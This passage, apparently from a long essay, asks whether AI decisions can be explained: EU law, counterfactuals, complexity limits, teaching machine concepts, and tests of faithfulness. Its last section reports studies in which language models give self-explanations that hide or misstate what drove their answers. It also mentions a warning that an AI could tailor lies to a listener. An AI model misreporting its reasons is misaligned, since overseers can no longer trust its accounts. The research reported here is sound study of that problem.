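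On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result it reached. The agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The judges relied partly on the purpose of Article 22, since people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. They also used Recital 71, which Wachter and her colleagues had set aside as not binding, to interpret the articles.

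People could not readily understand the algorithm itself or a detailed description of every step, so providing either would not be enough. Some evidence for this comes from research by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, cited by the legal blog Data Protection Report, in which people who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

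The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. Górski would instead emphasize justification. He argues that consumers need the facts and the relevant law joined by a logical argument. He is right that weights and formulas are of little use to a loan applicant, but CK had already received an account she could understand. Her problem was that it did not match what had happened to her. The Court ruled that if the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain the difference.

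The judgment does less to help people detect a false explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself, and warned that the right would be useless if companies could give false answers. The Court of Justice confirmed that she could check her personal data, but it did not adopt the expert's list or give her a general right to verify the agency's account. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied such requests if they would reveal trade secrets.

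An appeals panel could use the same procedure for evidence that would help evaders if disclosed, much as the judges in *Kadi* could see secret intelligence. This works only if someone on the panel's side can understand the material. Data Protection Report questions whether regulators have the expertise to assess even a credit agency's secrets. The blog also says it is unclear what a company must provide when its own developers don't fully understand the model. The Court held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so an organisation would apparently be in breach if no true explanation of its decision were simple enough to follow, even if it had done its best to provide one.

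### The AI Act's narrower right

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets people ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and excludes critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can create exceptions, and Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it therefore does not cover consumer credit scoring, because a separate directive on consumer credit applies instead.

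Explaining a system's role is also easier than explaining its output. An official could tell the university that the guardian's forecast was the main reason for the one-year bar. On a narrow reading of Article 86, that might be enough, even if nobody could explain the forecast.

People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that the European Parliament and Council approved in June and signed on 8 July, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A rejected job applicant could reply that Article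 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The omnibus also has a transitional rule that helps the company. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules begin, the Act will not apply to its operator unless the system's design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 86 therefore probably has little practical force for now, and some older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The omnibus also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them, so many will not know there is anything to ask about.

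The omnibus did not change the explanation rights in the GDPR or affect the judgment in CK's case. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package in November 2025, but in a separate bill that was not part of the law passed in July. That bill would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the proposed changes would also make it easier for companies to justify using personal data to train AI.

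### Reasons by the million

Social media companies already automate enforcement on a large scale. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to send a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and any use of automation, name the law or contract term that the content broke and explain why, and list the ways to appeal. All but the smallest online platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database.

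*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), by Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, counted 353 million statements of reasons from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, or about 41 every second. The total has since run into the billions. Companies can therefore give some sort of reason for every automated decision, even without a superintelligence.

The quality of the statements is less impressive. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of platform moderation during an election, reports from earlier research that social media platforms formally comply but omit many informative optional details. Their entries also conflict with their own transparency reports. Some researchers now use language models to connect the statements to the rules behind them. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), for example, maps the database's broad categories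 to the platforms' terms and conditions. This may help people who study moderation, but a rule that a second AI suggests afterwards is not necessarily the one the platform applied.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) assessed 25 real statements, each from a different platform, against ten questions about adequate record-keeping. Every published statement names the platform and records whether the decision was automated. But the study did not examine the versions that users received, which may have been fuller, and it does not treat gaps caused by excluding personal data as faults in the database. The public copies are therefore weak evidence of how well any one user understood a decision, but better evidence about the platforms as a whole, because researchers could compare them with the companies' published totals and find the discrepancies.

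A public register of the guardian's halts would allow the same comparison, and the guardian could easily write fuller reasons than a platform's form allows. But the Digital Services Act database records only restrictions, not similar posts that a platform left alone. A register designed the same way would omit the similar cases that the guardian did not halt, which someone claiming discrimination would need for comparison.

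### A counterfactual explanation for the halted job

After denying that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, Wachter and Mittelstadt worked with the computer scientist Chris Russell on what companies could usefully offer anyway. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which a company can provide without explaining its system's internal logic, and so without solving the technical problem of making a complex model understandable.

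For the halted job, the guardian might write:

> The guardian would have let the job continue if the 41 files in the project directory had held climate data instead of successive versions of a language model. It would also have allowed a training run that the treaty's technical body had approved and that stopped before 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which this cluster reaches in just under six days. The bar would have lasted six months instead of twelve if the university had not registered the run as a climate project.

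The first sentence gives the university something to contest. If its engineers can show that the files do hold climate data, then the halt was a mistake by the guardian's own account. The second gives it something to change, because next time it can apply for approval and plan a shorter run. The third does a little of both. The university could register its jobs properly in future, or argue that a clerk picked the wrong category on a form and that nobody tried to hide anything.

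Small omissions can make such advice misleading. Suppose the guardian had mentioned only the six days. The university might then start a five-day training run without seeking approval, and the guardian would halt it after 84 minutes, when the cluster passed 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the threshold above which the treaty requires approval. The explanation would have been true only for a run that already had approval.

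*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem using a loan. A bank rejects a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She gets a raise, saves for two years and applies again. She has assumed that having more than $14,000 would do no harm and that the advice would still hold once she was 34 and earning more, but with a complicated model, neither assumption has to be true.

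In Günther and colleagues' notation, the model gives each applicant *x* a score *f*(*x*) and approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold *t*. A counterfactual is a nearby case *x<sub>C</sub>* for which *f*(*x<sub>C</sub>*) ≥ *t*. It is stable if every case within some range around *x<sub>C</sub>* also passes, where the range extends above and below *x<sub>C</sub>*'s value for every feature. It is stable around the input if the same change would turn a refusal into an approval for everyone sufficiently similar to the applicant. They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. Even a stable one may be useless if the range is tiny.

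They propose that the organisation add a card stating how far its advice holds. In an example based on German credit data, the card includes advice to save 100 Deutschmarks and states that this stops working if the applicant opens a checking account, which few people would have guessed. A guardian's card could state that its advice applies to any cluster and any type of language model, but only with prior approval. If the card was true, the university would then know what it could rely on.

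A card does not show every change that would have altered the decision. There are usually many, and the guardian chooses which to mention. It could accurately tell the university about the saved models and leave out that it would also have let the job run if three researchers had held different passports. The Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case has the same weakness, because a credit agency could tell her what a higher income would have done and never mention her address. The panel could reduce this problem by choosing the changes itself and asking about nationality directly, although it would then need a way to test the answer.

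A counterfactual explanation also doesn't show that the rule was sound. Suppose the guardian had halted a real climate model because it counted the cloud network as prohibited AI, and told the university that the job could have continued without the network. That would be true, and the university could remove the network and resume work. But the panel still wouldn't know whether the treaty prohibits such networks, which is the question the university brought to it. To answer that question, the panel needs the guardian's reading of the treaty and an argument for that reading.

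## Are some decisions too complex to explain to people?

A court can require an explanation, as the Court of Justice did in CK's case, but a superintelligence might make decisions for which no explanation is both true and understandable.

An explanation can fail because it is too long for the panel to finish in the time it has, even if every step is simple. It can also fail because it depends on a concept that nobody on the panel has, such as a property of training runs that no human researcher has noticed. A hundred engineers can divide up a long explanation, but if none of them has the concept, someone has to teach it to them.

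### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claimed two impossibility results. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. The two claims are nearly the same, and both concern only "certain" decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program can explain itself fully, so the claims leave open whether a guardian's halts are among the decisions that can't be fully explained.

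His main example is a mortgage lender whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. The lender can disclose all hundred with their weights, which would mean little to the applicant, or it can name the two most important and leave out 98 others that also counted and might have changed the result. The trade-off is real, but if the other 98 together could not have outweighed the two, the lender can say so and give the applicant a short, true explanation.

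Yampolskiy uses data compression to argue that some decisions have no short explanation. It is a theorem that no method can shorten every string of N binary digits without losing information, because there are 2<sup>N</sup> such strings and only 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 shorter ones. Yampolskiy applies this to decisions by treating an explanation as a compressed copy of the data and model behind a decision. But the theorem shows only that some strings cannot be shortened. Most documents that people write compress well because they contain patterns, and Yampolskiy does not show that an AI's decisions are more like random strings than like documents. An appellant also does not usually need enough information to rebuild the whole model.

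Yampolskiy also invokes Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. That correspondence is his own, not part of the theorem, and he concedes that it need not preserve what the decisions are about. It also seems not to fit a guardian's decision to halt a job. Gödel's unprovable statements have no derivation within the system, but the guardian reaches its decision through a finite computation, which engineers with enough time could rerun.

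A third theorem concerns simple computing machines, which cannot recognise some patterns that machines with more memory can. Yampolskiy likens people to the simpler machines. He grants that with infinite time people would be in the same class as a superintelligence, so the comparison amounts to saying that people have limited speed and memory.

The rest of his case is analogy. Nobody has ever scored 250 on an IQ test, so he expects any concept that requires such a score to be beyond human understanding. He also thinks a scientist could probably explain quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves more easily than a superintelligence could explain some of its decisions to the smartest human. He may be right, but IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure how hard a concept is. The four-year-old also lacks language and schooling, which the reviewers have. Nobody knows whether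 adults face a similar barrier with harder concepts.

Yampolskiy ends with a much stronger claim, that a "non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". One of his own examples counts against it. A chess program that sacrifices its queen can explain the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation is accurate and non-trivial, and a patient player can follow it.

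### How long a complete explanation has to be

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a more precise result about length. They showed that an AI cannot perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short. They work with shortness because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of "interpretable", and people cannot interpret a text that is too long to read. The result uses three quantities:

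- **Log-perplexity** measures how well the AI performs. It is −log *Q*, where *Q* is the probability that the AI gave to the correct output. With logarithms to base 2, it is zero bits if the AI was certain of the right answer and one bit if it gave the right answer a probability of one half.
- **The length of a completely faithful explanation** is also in bits. An explanation is completely faithful, in Suzuki and Wang's sense, if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output the AI might give, as precisely as anyone likes.
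- **Conditional Kolmogorov complexity** is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. A line of code can print "01" a million times, so that string has low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it.

Write *X* for the case put to the AI, *Y* for the correct output, ℓ for the length of the explanation of the AI's behaviour in that case, and *C*(*Y*|*X*) for the conditional Kolmogorov complexity. E means the average over the cases that the AI meets. The theorem is then:

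E[−log *Q*(*Y*|*X*)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)] + *c*

The constant *c* is the same for every AI, case and output. The extra logarithm adds only about 40 bits for a million-bit explanation. So the sum of log-perplexity and explanation length cannot fall much below the complexity of the correct outputs.

Anyone who has the explanation can work out how probable each output was, and can then use a standard code that gives shorter labels to more probable outputs. The label for the correct output is about −log *Q* bits long. A fixed decoding program can reproduce the correct output from the explanation and this label, so their combined length cannot be much less than the complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces that output.

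If the correct outputs are complex, then either the AI does badly or its complete explanation is long. A possible exception is when the correct outputs are partly random, because even a perfect AI then has some log-perplexity, which might account for all of the complexity. Suzuki and Wang rule this out with an example in which the correct output is one fixed string without a pattern. A perfect AI then has a log-perplexity of zero, so the explanation has to supply all the information. The guardian's rulings are of this kind if every case before it has one right answer.

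Suzuki and Wang also estimate how long a person would take to read an AI model's code and weights, which are a completely faithful explanation of it. Even a small language model, with seven billion parameters stored at eight bits each, comes to 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night at the average speed for English would get through about four billion bits a year and finish in 14 years.

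### A million rulings, and one

The theorem applies to the guardian's policy as a whole if we treat many rulings as a single output. Suppose the input is a million case files and the correct output is a string of a million digits, with 1 for "halt" and 0 for "allow". If every correct ruling follows from the rule "halt any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations", and the files state each job's type and number of operations, a very short program can produce the whole string. But if the correct rulings have no pattern that a program can find in the files, their complexity is about a million bits. A complete account of the policy of a guardian that got them all right would have to be at least about that long, because anyone who had the account could use it to work out every ruling from the files.

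At Suzuki and Wang's rate, a person could read a million bits in a little over two hours. But the reader would learn nothing general from the text, because any pattern in it would have allowed a shorter version.

A treaty is more likely to produce a rule with exceptions. Suppose a one-page rule gives the right answer in 97% of the million cases, and the other 30,000 follow no pattern. Identifying those 30,000 takes about 194,000 bits, far more than fit on a page, so no one-page explanation could fully describe a guardian that made no mistakes. The treaty authority could publish the page along with all the exceptions, replace the guardian with a simpler system that follows the page and makes 30,000 mistakes, or keep the guardian and publish the page while admitting that it is incomplete.

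Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should design AI governance on the premise that explanations will never be completely faithful, and should aim to explain the parts that matter for each use. This seems right for a whole policy, because a treaty that promised a short account from which anyone could predict every ruling might be promising the impossible.

An appellant whose case is one of the 30,000 exceptions instead wants to know why the rule did not apply. The theorem does not require that explanation to be long. A single ruling is either "halt" or "allow", and a program that prints either word is only a few characters long, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at most a constant.

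The sentence "The guardian is certain to halt this job" is a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition because it gives the probability of both possible outputs. It doesn't give the university any reason for the decision. Their definition concerns what the AI does, whereas an appeals panel wants to know what produced the decision. Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem can cover this too if the values computed inside the AI count as part of its output. The output is then enormous, and a complete explanation of it might be nearly as large as the guardian itself. But such an explanation would have to cover everything that happened inside the AI, and no court asks an official for the equivalent.

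Even the result about whole policies has further limits. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. Since nobody managed to generate good text with small programs, they hypothesize that the environments where large AI systems work are complex. Nobody has tested whether the correct rulings under a treaty would be complex in the same way.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. "Play the move that comes out best after a search of every possible continuation" is a complete, one-line explanation of perfect chess, but nobody could carry out the search. A short explanation can therefore be useless, and a theorem about length does not cover this kind of difficulty.

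### Searching for common ground

Even if a short explanation of a ruling exists, the guardian still has to put it in terms that the particular panel understands. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that this can take too long even when both sides are honest, want to succeed and communicate perfectly.

They represent the explainer's knowledge as a network of *N<sub>R</sub>* concepts, with links between concepts that fit together. The listener shares *N<sub>K</sub>* of them. To explain an unfamiliar concept, the explainer must find one that the listener shares and then trace a path from it to the unfamiliar one. A biologist who wants to explain protein folding to a computer scientist might get there through the idea of optimisation. But the explainer does not know which concepts the listener shares, and has to try them one at a time. In the version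 that Truong and colleagues solve, every concept links directly to every other, so any shared concept will do. The expected number of attempts is then:

E(*T*) = *N<sub>R</sub>* / (*N<sub>K</sub>* + 1)

An explainer with a million concepts needs an average of 1,000 attempts if it shares 999 of them with the listener, and 10,000 if it shares only 99. At a minute per attempt, 1,000 attempts take about 17 hours and 10,000 take nearly a week without breaks. Extra knowledge increases the number of attempts if the listener does not share it. An explainer with ten million concepts, the same 999 of them shared, would need an average of 10,000 attempts.

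The explainer may also sensibly give up early, because each failure is evidence that the listener shares fewer concepts with the explainer than the explainer had hoped. If every possible amount of overlap seems equally likely at the start, the first attempt has a one in two chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to about one in three, and after 98 failures it is one in a hundred. It is rational to stop once the likely benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the effort, even if that attempt would have used a shared concept. Explainers who start out confident that the listener shares many of their concepts keep trying for longer.

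All this assumes that the explainer cannot see what the listener knows. That assumption suits an engineer with ten minutes to explain a diagnostic program to a doctor, but it fits a superintelligence poorly, since a superintelligence could read everything the reviewers had published and ask them questions before it began. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that an AI that teaches scientists should model their background knowledge and adapt its teaching to it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that an AI could give a person examples of a concept and write quizzes to find the gaps in their understanding. A guardian that already knew of one suitable concept would need one attempt where the formula predicts 10,000.

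Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to trust AI systems they cannot understand. For a guardian, the search problem alone does not justify that conclusion. But their model understates the difficulty of explaining a decision after the search, because it assumes the listener accepts any path, however long. They acknowledge that real knowledge is sparsely linked, so the path from a concept the panel knows to the one the guardian used might pass through hundreds of new ones. If the guardian knew the panel well, it could pick the shortest path, but even that might take years to teach. The same knowledge of the panel would help it choose whichever account they were most likely to believe. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could fit its lies to a particular person's mental capacity.

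### Alien concepts

Some concepts may be impossible to explain to people. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider the concepts that a machine uses and people do not. People could learn some of these with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. The paper uses the term "alien concepts" for those that have no effective translation into human terms. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network reaches its answers from what happens inside it, would be in serious trouble if networks relied mostly on alien concepts.

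Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. People may take as long as they need and use concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both forms as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and leave it to others to define the class of intelligences to which the principle applies.

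The idea resembles one from the physicist David Deutsch and borrows from computer science. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and human minds might be general-purpose explainers in the same sense. This is an appealing answer to Yampolskiy's example of the four-year-old, because it would mean that adults have already passed the last threshold in understanding and need only more time and memory to understand anything else.

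But an appeals panel has limited time. A slow computer can imitate a fast one, yet take a thousand years over a calculation that the fast one finishes in an afternoon. So even if the strong principle is true, the university's panel might not be able to understand the forecast behind the one-year bar before the bar expires. The weak principle gives the university even less reason to expect the panel to understand the forecast, because it may well be among the things that people cannot understand.

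Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that the best explanation depends on what the listener already knows and what they want to use it for. An engineer who wants to guarantee how a system will behave needs far more precision than one who wants to adjust it roughly. The panel only has to understand the guardian's concept well enough to say whether this forecast justified a year, which may be a good deal easier than learning to make forecasts with it.

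### Teaching grandmasters what a machine had learned

Chess offers some evidence about whether experts can learn concepts that a machine discovered. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the patterns inside the program's network. A machine that learned without human examples can therefore still share many concepts with the people it explains its decisions to, at least when both have learned the same game.

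In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and humans did not. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find candidates, they looked for directions that separated the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position from sequences it had considered and rejected. They then tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, and dropped 97.6% of the candidates at this stage. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones well enough.

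Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts, three or four each. Each player attempted puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
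| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White stands better after the sacrifice if Black's pawn has advanced, but loses if the pawn is still on its original square. The point is clear enough once someone has seen those moves, although the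 players called some of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and four players are too few for it to be more than that. The second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves, and the experiment had no untaught group to compare them with. Schut and colleagues think this second explanation is less likely because the players already look for unobvious moves professionally.

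The selection of concepts matters more than the sample size for the question of alien concepts. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already proved teachable to another version of AlphaZero. The rejected candidates may have been mostly noise or peculiarities of a single position, but any concept too strange to teach would have been rejected too. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the same study, described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Because of the selection, the experiment can support this claim for only some of that knowledge.

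The players learned the concepts from examples, without being told in words what they were, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own written descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. This would be awkward in an appeal, because a statement of reasons has to be in words and the university needs something it can dispute. Reviewers might study forty past cases and get a sense of which universities the guardian considers dangerous, yet be unable to write down what they had learned.

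### From the chessboard to the panel

The grandmasters were about as well placed to learn as anyone could be, since they were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players and had studied chess all their lives. Reviewers with a background in law would start much further behind. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether language models could teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Participants either taught themselves, read explanations generated by an AI pipeline, or read short explanations by human experts. They practised on electrical circuits and then took tests in two other domains with a similar structure. The AI-generated explanations were not good enough to teach the strategy, though later language models may well teach better than those of 2025.

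Chess also makes it easy to see that a new idea is good, because the player who uses it wins. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) notes that games remain a rare example of machines shaping how people solve problems. It lists conditions for people to take up a strategy that a machine has found, including that they can learn it, pass it on, and easily recognise that it works better than their own. The guardian's forecasts would mostly fail the last condition. If the guardian bars the university for a year because of what its researchers would otherwise build, they never build it, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

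A panel could at least test whether it had understood an explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends testing whether people can use what an AI has taught them to solve problems they could not solve before, as the grandmasters did. The guardian might spend two weeks teaching the reviewers how it judges which research groups are close to a dangerous system. The treaty authority would then ask them to predict what the guardian had forecast in thirty closed cases. If they did no better than they had before the teaching, the explanation would have failed, however clear it had seemed. If they got 27 right, they would have learned something about how the guardian forecasts. They would still need separate evidence that its forecasts are accurate, because reviewers could learn to predict a guardian's mistakes just as well.

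## Do AI systems state the reasons that moved them?

A panel could fully understand the guardian's explanation and still not know whether it describes what produced the decision. No guardian exists to test, but researchers have tested dozens of language models, the systems behind chatbots. After answering a question, these models can give a self-explanation, an account in ordinary language of why they answered as they did. Self-explanations contain information about how the models decide, but some are badly misleading, and readers can't reliably identify those by how convincing they sound.

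### Changing the case and asking again

Because researchers cannot look up the true reason for a model's answer, they test the stated reason indirectly. They record the model's answer and explanation, change something in the case and ask again. If the answer reverses, a faithful explanation should have mentioned what they changed. If they remove what the explanation relied on and the answer stays the same, the explanation is suspect.

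Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in some trials they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Hidden cues like this one cut accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. The models' explanations argued for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

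The models wrote this reasoning before they gave their answers, so the legal bar on after-the-fact rationalisation would not have applied to it if a court had considered only its timing.

Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in questions for newer models that reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

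Planted cues are becoming less useful as a test because the latest models are harder to sway. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test that relies on a weakness stops giving results once the weakness disappears, even if the models' explanations are no more faithful than before.

An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the one being tested. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model may answer differently because someone removed a comma, or may give two different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore need to repeat each question and test changes that should not matter.

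### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues based their own test on the idea that an explanation of how a model decides should help an observer predict what the model will decide in a similar case.

In one task, a language model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. Five other language models then predict what the first model will conclude about a second patient, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The second patient comes from the same real dataset and differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Using real patients keeps the comparison realistic, whereas inserting random words often produces cases that would not occur in practice.

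Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *A*<sub>1</sub> the share with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose the panel's engineers try to predict the guardian's rulings on 100 jobs similar to the university's. They get 70 right knowing only how it ruled on the university, and 79 right after also reading its statement of reasons. The NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.3, because reading the statement cut their mistakes by 30%, from 30 to 21. A score of 1 would mean they made no mistakes after reading it, and a negative score would mean they made more than before.

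Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about illness, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers, removing between 11% and 37% of their mistakes on average. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable because the models did not always answer consistently, but not all of them. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question would have avoided 78% of the mistakes, while the model's explanations removed only 36%.

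The average includes some very bad explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. This happened about 15% of the time with the smallest model and between 5% and 9% of the time with the leading commercial models.

GPT-5.2 produced one of these explanations in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the sexes of the pedestrians. The principle still required the car to continue, but this time GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women, which nobody could have guessed from its explanation.

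A reviewer who read only the first ruling would have found a neutral principle correctly applied. A guardian's statement about saved models could look just as neutral even if the researchers' nationalities had determined its decision. But the evidence does not suggest that models mostly misreport to hide prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most misleading about the effects of education and occupation, and were not misleading more often when race, sex or age was changed. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly struggled to put the relevant considerations into words.

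### How much of this is self-knowledge?

An explanation could help with prediction because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements scored 31.7%.

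Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Their results support this, but outsiders achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. A competent outsider who knew only the case and the ruling could apparently write a statement of reasons almost as useful for prediction as the decision-maker's own. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a statement came from the process that produced the decision.

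Greater capability may not fix this. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness improved with size among smaller models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a steadier improvement with a different test. They asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it, then gave them the edited text to judge. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, but the largest models had only a little over 70 billion parameters.

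Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking each model to identify the key evidence before it edited the text. The edits then became smaller and more closely matched the evidence human readers had marked, but they reversed the model's verdict less often. Asking for the kind of reasons people expect made the explanations look better but describe the model's behaviour less accurately. A treaty that required a guardian to write like a judge might have the same effect.

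Wording can also affect what a model says about its own condition. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. Some could use a tool described as clearing "processing strain", although it had no effect on the task. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it, more than after a tool with a neutral description. Szeider allows that the wording may have changed some internal state, which the ratings reported correctly. Even so, the ratings did not show how the task was going, and a panel should be careful with a guardian's report that it felt sure of a forecast.

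### Supplying the missing fact

Decision-makers often explain a rejection by saying what was missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons by supplying the missing fact.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one film from a list of six. Its stated reason for ruling out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving 2010 as the year the director died. The sentence was false, but the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing. Asked again, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

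Rastogi repeated this with hundreds of questions, and also added both kinds of sentence to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. The table below counts the cases where only one of two edits made the model choose the candidate with the edited profile. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second.

| Models and number of candidates | Edits compared | Only the first edit worked | Only the second edit worked | Odds ratio | Held up after correction for 12 comparisons |
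|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both for the rejected candidate | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | Yes |
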